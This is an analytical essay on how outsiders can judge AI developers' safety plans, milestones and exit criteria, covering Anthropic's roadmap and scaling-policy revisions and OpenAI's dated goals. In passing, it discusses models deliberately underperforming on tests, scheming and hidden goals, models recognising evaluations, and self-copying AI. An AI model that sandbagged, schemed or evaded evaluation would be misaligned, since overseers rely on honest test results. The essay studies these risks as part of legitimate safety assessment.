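Outsiders can test some of these assumptions sooner than others. The third will be wrong if the decade ends without human-level AI. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. This fits Bowman's assumption, but it is another forecast from the same company, so it isn't independent evidence. Nobody can test the fourth directly until human-level AI exists. Evidence on the fifth has to come from controlled experiments and smaller accidents, because nobody should test it by carelessly releasing a dangerous system.

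If the seventh assumption is right, developers should find that keeping models aligned takes more work with each generation, unless their methods improve at the same rate. Transformer reported that parts of alignment were proving easier than people had feared. This is some evidence against the assumption, but it doesn't show that alignment is getting easier. To test the trend properly, a developer would have to apply the same alignment methods to models of different sizes and publish the results.

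Bowman points out an eighth assumption, of a kind that planners rarely look for. The plan's structure assumes that the danger from AI will rise roughly in step with its abilities. If a fairly weak model turned out to be extremely dangerous, the world would face problems from the third period with only the first period's preparations in place. Bowman therefore takes the goals more seriously than the division into periods.

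*The Checklist* also suggests a way to judge a company's safety policy. If another AI developer adopted a well-written policy and put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. Bowman calls this the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It is a good test for outsiders because it doesn't require trusting anyone's intentions.

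A policy can also change after other plans have come to rely on it. When Bowman wrote *The Checklist*, Anthropic's policy was to pause if it could not show that it had dealt with a serious risk. According to GovAI, the company dropped that commitment in the 2026 version of the policy. *The Checklist* still describes the old policy, so it would mislead a reader who did not check its date.

### Should developers have to justify their assumptions?

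In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose making this kind of openness compulsory. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They examine the tests that developers use to show that a model is not dangerous. A developer thinks of ways the model could cause harm, designs safer substitute tasks that require similar abilities, and sees whether the model can do them. If it can't, the developer concludes that the model is safe to release.

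Barnett and Thiergart identify ten assumptions behind that conclusion. They ask whether a developer could justify each one, both for misuse by people and for AI that causes harm on its own.

| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| **Testing an existing model** | |
| Testers have thought of every important way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse. Much harder for AI acting alone, which may notice methods that people don't |
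| A model that fails the substitute task would fail the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse. Unclear for AI acting alone |
| Testers have brought out the model's full abilities | Perhaps for misuse. Unclear for AI acting alone, which might underperform on purpose |
| **Predicting future models** | |
| Testers have thought of every important new way to cause harm | Not yet for misuse. Not feasible for AI acting alone |
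| The substitute tasks measure the early warning signs | Same difficulties as for an existing model |
| The warning signs must appear before the danger | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have brought out all the early abilities | Same difficulties as for an existing model |
| There is enough time between the warning and the danger | No |
| Testers are tracking everything that makes AI more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
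| Testers' forecasts are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and their reasons for believing them, except where publishing them would be dangerous. Independent experts would review the reasons. If a developer gave no reasons, or the experts found them inadequate, regulators could stop development until the developer gave adequate ones.

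Barnett and Thiergart disagree most directly with Google DeepMind about the gap between the warning and the danger. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argue from past models that large, sudden leaps are rare, so there should usually be time to react. Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind a high-risk system to hold with very high probability, and they say nobody can predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. Both could be right about the evidence, because Shah and colleagues are asking what usually happens, while Barnett and Thiergart are asking what a regulator can safely rely on.

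Barnett and Thiergart say that several of the ten assumptions can't be justified today, so a regulator who applied their proposed rule strictly would have to stop work on any model judged high-risk. People who think the benefits of AI outweigh the danger will reject this. But they could still accept the part of the proposal that calls for a published list of assumptions, which would be useful to donors and researchers even if no regulator had the power to halt anything.

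### Safety cases are about models

A safety case does something similar for a single AI system. Shah and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. They describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer uses test results to argue that the model lacks the skills to cause severe harm. If the model does have those skills, the developer has to use the results of determined attempts to break its safeguards to argue that they are strong enough. Shah and colleagues admit that researchers can measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard but can't yet translate that well into an overall level of risk.

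A developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon because the model failed certain laboratory-planning tasks. Those failures support the claim only if an amateur would need help with those tasks and the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. A reviewer can challenge each part of this argument separately, much as an evaluator can test each link in a theory of change.

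A safety case is an argument that one system is safe in a particular setting, so it can't show that an organisation's work is making AI safer in general. A company could have an excellent safety case for this year's model and no workable plan for the much more powerful model it hopes to build next. An interpretability nonprofit that never releases a model has nothing to write a safety case about, but it still needs a theory of change.

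Bowman expected much of Anthropic's safety research to have its effect by supplying evidence for safety cases, which would then influence decisions about security and release. He suggested that the company keep a few draft safety cases and choose research that might fill the gaps in them. When a developer publishes a safety case, outsiders can look for the research that a team said would matter and ask whether the argument would have been weaker without it.

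### Theories of change written by other people

Donors learn about many organisations' theories of change second-hand. The largest collection of these accounts is in the yearly review of technical AI safety by Arb Research, a research consultancy. The 2025 edition covers about 70 research agendas and links to about 800 papers, posts and other pages. Most agendas come with a short theory of change, a list of people and some criticisms. Arb Research acknowledges that its staff spent only about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They asked 10 friends in the field to review a draft and then 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

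Several organisations may work on the same agenda, and a single organisation may work on several. A programme such as MATS, which trains researchers, doesn't belong to any one agenda, because its theory of change depends on what its trainees go on to do. The next table pairs some agendas with an organisation known for working on each, and adds something missing from Arb Research's short version.

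| Organisation | Agenda | Theory of change, in brief | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Measuring how long a task AI can complete alone | The measurements show when models gain dangerous abilities | Someone acts on the warning |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing whether AI can copy itself | The tests show when to tighten controls, before anyone loses control of a model | Developers allow the tests and respond in time |
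| Apollo Research | Testing for scheming, when a model secretly pursues its own goals | Studying a model's reasoning shows whether its good behaviour is genuine | The reasoning that testers see reflects what the model is doing |
| Timaeus | Studying how structures form inside a model during training | Researchers can see dangers emerging and step in early | Developers let them change how large models are trained |
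| LawZero | Building AI that explains the world but does not act in it | Such AI can advance science and check the actions of riskier systems | Companies choose to use it |

These summaries help outsiders find their way around the field, but they are a risky basis for judging an organisation. METR's founder, for example, described a further step that the summary leaves out, in which METR recommends safeguards based on test results. Someone who read only the summary could criticise METR for a gap that its founder had partly filled.

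Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the same theory of change, word for word, in its *Inference-time* (2025) entry on steering and its *Inoculation prompting* (2025) entry. Steering means changing a model's internal activity or its choice of words while it is running. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. The two methods work differently, so one could succeed while the other failed.

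The website repeats the passage on each method's page because the full review presents it as a general theory for a whole family of methods that adjust models step by step. But the passage is mostly a list of assumptions, for example that progress is smooth and that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard for models. It contains no explanation of how steering or inoculation prompting would make AI safer. Someone who read only one of the pages could easily mistake the passage for a theory specific to that method.

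Other entries are more specific. According to the *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry, researchers who work on concrete problems can quickly build tools for monitoring and controlling models, with a measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. An outsider could ask which tools they built and what effect those had. The most testable entry may be the one on heuristic explanations, a mathematical approach to predicting what a neural network will do. Its current target is a method that is provably at least as accurate as running the network many times and counting the results, so an outsider could check whether anyone has produced such a proof.

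Readers also found errors in Arb Research's review. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that three papers or posts in the company's entry had working links but titles that did not match any real publication. The entry also listed a criticism that did not seem to exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up, and did not know whether other sections had the same problem. Arb Research told another reader that its staff had written the whole review. According to its notes on method, they used language models for narrow tasks such as sorting links and final formatting, and checked the results closely.

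## What makes a milestone capable of failing?

An organisation can publish a long list of milestones that it has no risk of missing. A milestone is informative only if the organisation could miss it and other people could see that it had.

Suppose an interpretability team promises that by 30 June 2027 its tool will find at least eight of ten flaws that an outside group has hidden in a model. The outside group will publish the score, and if the tool finds fewer than five flaws, the team will give up the method. This promise has a result (finding hidden flaws), a date, a pass mark fixed beforehand (eight out of ten), a grader and a consequence.

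The promise becomes easier to keep if any of these parts is missing. Without a date, the team can always say it is nearly there. Without a figure, it can call finding six flaws a success. If the team hides the flaws itself, it may choose ones that its tool is good at finding. If a low score has no consequence, the team can publish it and carry on, although donors may still react. If the promised result is only "progress on detecting deception", almost any work will count.

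### Outputs and outcomes

"We will write a report by April" is a milestone about an output. The team would probably finish the report whether or not its theory was right, so the report is weak evidence for the theory. "Our system will find more flaws than outside testers do" is about an outcome, because the team could work hard and still not achieve it.

Output milestones still help outsiders catch implementation failures. If a team can't finish a report on time, a donor has reason to doubt its harder promises. Output milestones also suit the start of a project, when nobody knows enough to set a sensible target. But an organisation that sets only output milestones can meet all of them without making anything safer.

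Some promises fall between the two. A developer that promises to check every new model for hidden goals controls whether it runs the check, so running it isn't an outcome. But the developer has to accept a possible delay to each new model's release. Keeping such a promise for years is better evidence of commitment than writing one report, though it doesn't show that the check works.

### Anthropic's eight goals

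Outsiders can check Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap more easily than most plans, because the company archives its old wording and stated its confidence in several goals. Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. The table uses the roadmap's 19 October update and its archive of closed goals.

| Goal | Due | Confidence stated in the archive | Later changes | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
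| Start one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two projects followed, with their own dates | Completed, announced 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Anthropic decided in May not to set a follow-up goal | Report completed 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | None | Completed, announced 8 July |
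| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for most of the alignment assessments, moderate for their interpretability parts and for oversight of training data | Anthropic reworded one promise in July | Retired 19 October, with a shortfall |
| Outdo outside testers at getting past the filters on chemical and biological weapons | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
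| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Not yet archived | None | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet archived | None | Open |
| Make a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet archived | Anthropic added data-centre and platform security in October | Open |

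Three of the five closed goals were outputs: starting projects, writing a report and publishing proposals. Anthropic says it completed all three, and it had been highly confident about two of them. It announced two a day after their due dates and the other a week after. It finished the data-retention report on time, but didn't say exactly when it had finished the other two.

Outsiders can use the stated confidence to check whether a company is grading itself generously. If "moderate" means a 60 per cent chance, a company with five independent moderate-confidence goals should meet all five only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A company that kept meeting every goal it had called uncertain would probably be understating its chances or grading itself too generously. Anthropic has closed too few goals for this check, and it hasn't said what percentage "moderate" stands for.

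A date also has to come early enough to be useful. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time its AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. But its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027.

### A goal that could have failed

The red-teaming goal had the best test. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters. In February it promised to develop an internal method that did at least as well, judged by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The company called this a research problem and said progress might be hard to predict.

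Anthropic could not guarantee a pass, because it was competing with people trying to win money. It finished almost three months early. In its October figures, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

These figures don't quite measure what Anthropic promised in February, which was to match the "collective abilities" of all the participants. The published comparison is with the best single entry for each question and filter. If fifty people each find a different way past a filter, a system could beat the best of them and still miss the other forty-nine ways. Anthropic did judge that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, but it published only a short summary and promised a longer post. The 24 comparisons also used only eight questions, so they aren't fully independent.

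Even so, this was a success at something difficult. The next step in the theory of change is for Anthropic to fix the weaknesses its system finds, which the goal didn't cover.

### Goals that moved or disappeared

In April Anthropic set deadlines for two of the security projects it had earlier made it a goal to start. In one, staff would mock up how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. They had until 15 May to finish an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

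Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It said that it wanted to put the resources into its broader security goal, and that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, but had prioritised other work over physical security. The April wording leaves unclear whether this counts as a miss. The deadline covered only the inventory and the analysis, so if the promise is read narrowly, Anthropic exceeded it by building prototypes. But physical security was a named part of the wider project, which had no final date, and on that broader reading Anthropic left out part of the work. It could have avoided the ambiguity by writing down in April what would count as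 finished.

The other project was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that the company can prove which model produced them. This would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had secretly altered a model. The company built a prototype and now signs all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. But when Anthropic graded the project, it renamed it "inference verification", because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The change may be sensible, but a broader description is easier to satisfy. Outsiders can examine a technical research post on provable inference, which is linked from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

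The data-retention goal was almost impossible to fail. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to write an internal report on the subject and then, within six weeks, either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. In May it announced that it would not publish one, saying that it was already undertaking a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it.

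Either announcement would have kept the promise, so after writing the report Anthropic could fail only by staying silent. One of its newer goals has the same form. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic is to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. A promise like this at least guarantees outsiders an explanation.

### The alignment goal

The goal of upholding Claude's constitution came closest to asking whether Anthropic's models are safe. It combined several promises:

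| What Anthropic promised | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution in step with the internal one | Kept |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | Ran the check, then stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Use interpretability in its alignment assessments, aiming to learn more than behaviour alone reveals | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the documents published with new models |
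| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |

In July, Anthropic had changed its promise about the constitution. It had originally promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time whenever a model takes months to train. Readers can see the difference because Anthropic kept both wordings of the promise.

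Anthropic had reasonable grounds for dropping the routine check of training data. But when a check finds nothing, the data may be clean or the check may be unable to spot problems. The company could test the check by planting violations in a sample and counting how many it catches. It didn't mention such a test in its update.

The interpretability entry also leaves out the most important result. Anthropic had aimed for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It reported that it uses interpretability tools widely, but not whether they had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed.

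Outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall in red-teaming was, because Anthropic had promised only to be thorough. For the red-teaming it did, the company built deliberately misaligned models to see whether its assessments would catch them. This work matters to Anthropic's wider argument because its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives experience with adversarially designed training as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

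Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals work best for alignment. By late November it had not added a replacement.

Only one of the roadmap's goals is due in December 2026. Anthropic has promised that by 15 December it will publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. On 5 December it was too early to grade this goal.

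### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has set dates for both safety and capability:

| Goal | Announced | Due | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Safety | OpenAI closed the team in 2024, and the deadline is still ahead |
| Devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to that problem | July 2023 | July 2027 | Safety | OpenAI said in 2024 that it was keeping a broader version of the pledge |
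| Build an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Capability | OpenAI declared it met |
| Build an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Capability | Open |

The safety goals belonged to a programme called Superalignment. OpenAI gave itself four years to find out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received the share of computing power it was promised.

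OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than AI safety in general. Under the broader version, OpenAI could count work on making today's products safer toward the pledge.

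The pledge also sounded larger than it was. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people took it to mean a fifth of whatever the company had. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 per cent of its total four years later. OpenAI did not publish the 2023 amount or regular figures on how much it had put towards the pledge, so outsiders could not check the pledge even though it contained a number and a date.

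Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced the capability goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the first goal met in *Research acceleration*. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

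OpenAI's evidence included how much its staff used AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. These figures measure inputs and activity. As eWeek pointed out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Success rates are closer to what the goal was about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's November figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

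| Type of task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

The agents improved a great deal in seven months, although OpenAI warned that its researchers may also have changed the tasks they gave the agents. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400 by October. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. This is better evidence than the spending figures that the agents are useful.

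None of this shows whether OpenAI met its goal, because the company hadn't said how often an intern has to succeed. Both time bands stop well short of "a few days", but OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so a system could qualify without finishing many tasks alone. OpenAI's claim is reasonable on a loose reading of the definition, but a sceptic could apply a stricter one.

OpenAI has until March 2028 to build the automated researcher, so it still has time to set a better test. For example, it could ask outside scientists to choose twenty research projects and say beforehand what would count as completing each one.

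OpenAI hopes this capability will improve safety, because an automated researcher could also do alignment research. Meeting the goal doesn't show that this causal link in its theory of change holds. In the post declaring success, OpenAI said it could not assume that progress in alignment would keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's contributions classified as safety and alignment work rose by 77 per cent between January and September, but that measures effort, not whether its models became safer.

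### The 2027 interpretability goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a very ambitious goal for a safety outcome.

The milestone is also hard to grade because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can work out what share of them a tool has found. Researchers can instead hide known flaws in a model and count how many the tool detects, though these flaws may differ from those that arise naturally. The date is unclear too, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

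The public evidence does not show that Anthropic has reached this goal. The company's October 2026 update gave no detection rate. In February, it had only moderate confidence in a much easier interpretability goal, and warned that applying the methods to a new model might take longer than releasing the model. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed as limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

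Anthropic could still reach the goal if it has until the end of 2027. For outsiders to check whether it succeeded, Anthropic would have to say which problems it is counting and how many of them its tools find.

### When organisations grade themselves

Many people objected less to OpenAI's result than to OpenAI being the one to announce it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, measured the result and published the grade. The same is true of Anthropic's roadmap. The nutrition project in Bangladesh shows why this matters. The World Bank staff responsible for the project rated it satisfactory, but a separate department lowered the rating.

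An organisation that grades its own work can get a flattering result without being dishonest. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and its September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier counts 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 uncertain cases. The published success rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Leaving out uncertain cases is defensible, but someone with no stake in the result should make that choice, or OpenAI should publish the number of uncertain cases.

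Self-grading still has some value. Anthropic admitted that it had done less red-teaming than it intended, and outsiders would probably not have found this out otherwise. A company has little reason to invent a failure, so such an admission is more believable than a claim of success. Anthropic (2026) also publishes an annual assessment of its progress towards its charter, with a closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its mission. The trust is more detached than the staff who did the work, but it is still part of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic has since given independent evaluators access inside the company, and they could check future grades.

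Honest grading doesn't make up for a goal that was too easy. In February Anthropic wrote that its current practices were already fairly similar to the alignment assessments it was promising. Such a goal may keep a good practice going, but it requires little change. Outsiders can spot easy goals by asking whether the organisation already does what it promises, whether it controls the result, and whether it has allowed itself another way to meet the goal.

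Outsiders can also encourage easy goals without meaning to. If donors and journalists treat every missed date as a scandal, organisations will promise reports instead of results. Outsiders learn more from a team that says beforehand it has a 40 per cent chance of success, tries something difficult and fails than from a team that delivers its report on time.

### Do non-binding goals put pressure on a company?

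Anthropic can miss any goal on its roadmap without having to stop anything. It argues that publishing a goal still acts as a "forcing function", because a public date helps people in different departments agree on what to do first. It believes its wider safety policy had this effect on an earlier set of protections. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out.

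In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that sets out Anthropic's theory of change, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary practices also put pressure on competitors. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, a promise can have effects even when no regulator enforces it.

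The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is one executive's recollection, and Amodei has a stake in the strategy. Outsiders could test the mechanism by choosing several of Anthropic's practices, recording when the company adopted each one, and looking for dated evidence that competitors copied it. They would also have to consider other explanations, such as a new law or an accident that worried the whole industry.

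The roadmap's history is mixed evidence about whether public deadlines create pressure inside the company. A public date did not stop Anthropic from moving resources away from the mock-up of extreme security, but the resources went to another public goal. When Anthropic declined to set a new goal on data retention, it said that a date would not help. We have no comparison case to show whether it would have built its automated red-teaming system as quickly without a public deadline.

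The company could provide better evidence by comparing its public goals with similar internal ones. If it usually finished the public ones sooner, and they weren't easier, publishing them probably helped.

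## Do organisations say in advance what would make them stop?

An exit criterion is a stronger promise than a goal on Anthropic's roadmap, because the organisation says beforehand what would make it stop or change course. AI companies have published several such criteria. They paused or delayed work several times in 2026, but none publicly said that a published criterion had required a pause or delay.

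### The parts of an exit criterion

Suppose a bed-net charity suspects that families in one district are not using its nets. It could promise to stop there under certain conditions:

| Part | A firm version | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Observable condition | An outside survey measures how many households sleep under the nets | Staff feel that take-up is disappointing |
| Threshold | Below 40 per cent, two years running | "Too low" |
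| Decider | The board, within a month of the survey | Nobody in particular |
| Action | The charity stops buying nets for the district | The charity reviews the programme |
| Let-out | The year doesn't count if floods drove people from their homes | The charity may carry on if circumstances justify it |

Exceptions to a promise to stop are sometimes reasonable. A promise with no exceptions can force a foolish decision, and people who foresee this will ignore the promise. If the organisation writes down a narrow exception in advance, outsiders can check whether the organisation kept to it.

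An organisation can usually rewrite its own promise before the condition is met, and this is often a bigger loophole than any in the text. Many promises are also incomplete. For example, Evidence Action agreed to a large trial of No Lean Season without saying what result would end the programme.

### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It relied on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a given safeguard, or to pause, if a model reaches a given capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to guard it more strictly against misuse and theft.

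Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because nobody knew what safeguards such capable models would need. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless use of AI making a global catastrophe imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

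Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times. The table is based on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as the latest version on 2 December 2026.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically. Full tests can be six months apart instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
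| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | A public roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
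| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | For new kinds of weapon, a model must be able to replace a rare expert, where significant help used to be enough | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 now counts, where it used to have to be far worse |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 or more employees, instead of all with regular clearance, must get the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

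In October 2024, Anthropic also reported four failures to follow the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three cases, its remedy included changing the text of the policy. That may have been sensible for a three-day delay, but a company that resolved every breach this way could return to compliance without changing its behaviour.

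The main if-then commitment had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, so it acted as a precaution rather than waiting for proof.

In the same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

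### Anthropic grades its own theory of change

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) did something unusual. It set out the theory of change behind the policy in four parts, and said which had worked:

| Part | What Anthropic hoped | Its verdict | Its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure inside the company | Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model | Worked | It built better filters in order to meet ASL-3 |
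| A "race to the top" | Other companies would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | Worked | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish theirs |
| Agreement about risks | A model crossing a threshold would persuade companies and governments to act | Mostly failed | It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed |
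| Help with the hardest safeguards | Governments would coordinate safeguards that no company can achieve alone | Failed so far | Governments moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth |

As with the roadmap, Anthropic's admissions of failure are easier to believe than its claims of success. There is fairly good evidence of pressure inside the company, because Anthropic can point to specific filters it built to meet a specific requirement, but only people inside could say whether it would have built them anyway.

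The evidence for the race to the top is weaker. The order of events fits, since OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR was promoting the same idea. To credit Anthropic, an evaluator would want evidence that would be unlikely if these other influences alone had prompted the frameworks, such as a planning document in which a competitor gives Anthropic's policy as its reason for publishing one.

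Anthropic explained in the most detail why its thresholds hadn't created agreement about risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, developers have released more powerful models than the one it tested.

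An exit criterion fails in this situation even if everyone is honest, because nobody can reliably tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic could still be cautious about its own models, but it could hardly ask rivals to accept expensive safeguards based on a result it was unsure about itself.

For the fourth part, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause for years.

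### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. They call for developers of the most capable models to make a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe.

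Anthropic stopped listing controls for future safety levels and promised the roadmap and a risk report every three to six months instead. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge the risk themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must also approve. This check is useful because that is the argument a company in a race is most tempted to make.

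Most of Anthropic's additions in 2026 concern what it will publish and who will read it, but it also removed a promise about what it would do. Outsiders can now learn more about the danger, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

### When would Anthropic have to stop now?

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Let-out |
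|---|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, delaying as needed | Anthropic judges this by its own best efforts |
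| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic doesn't have to delay |

Neither of the first two promises covers a close race in which one rival is careless. This is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, and it looks more likely than the other two. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a long lead.

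The second situation is demanding because it requires good evidence about every rival. With four rivals and an independent 70 per cent chance of getting strong enough evidence about each, Anthropic would have it for all four only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

Both promises also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic has had trouble defining. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

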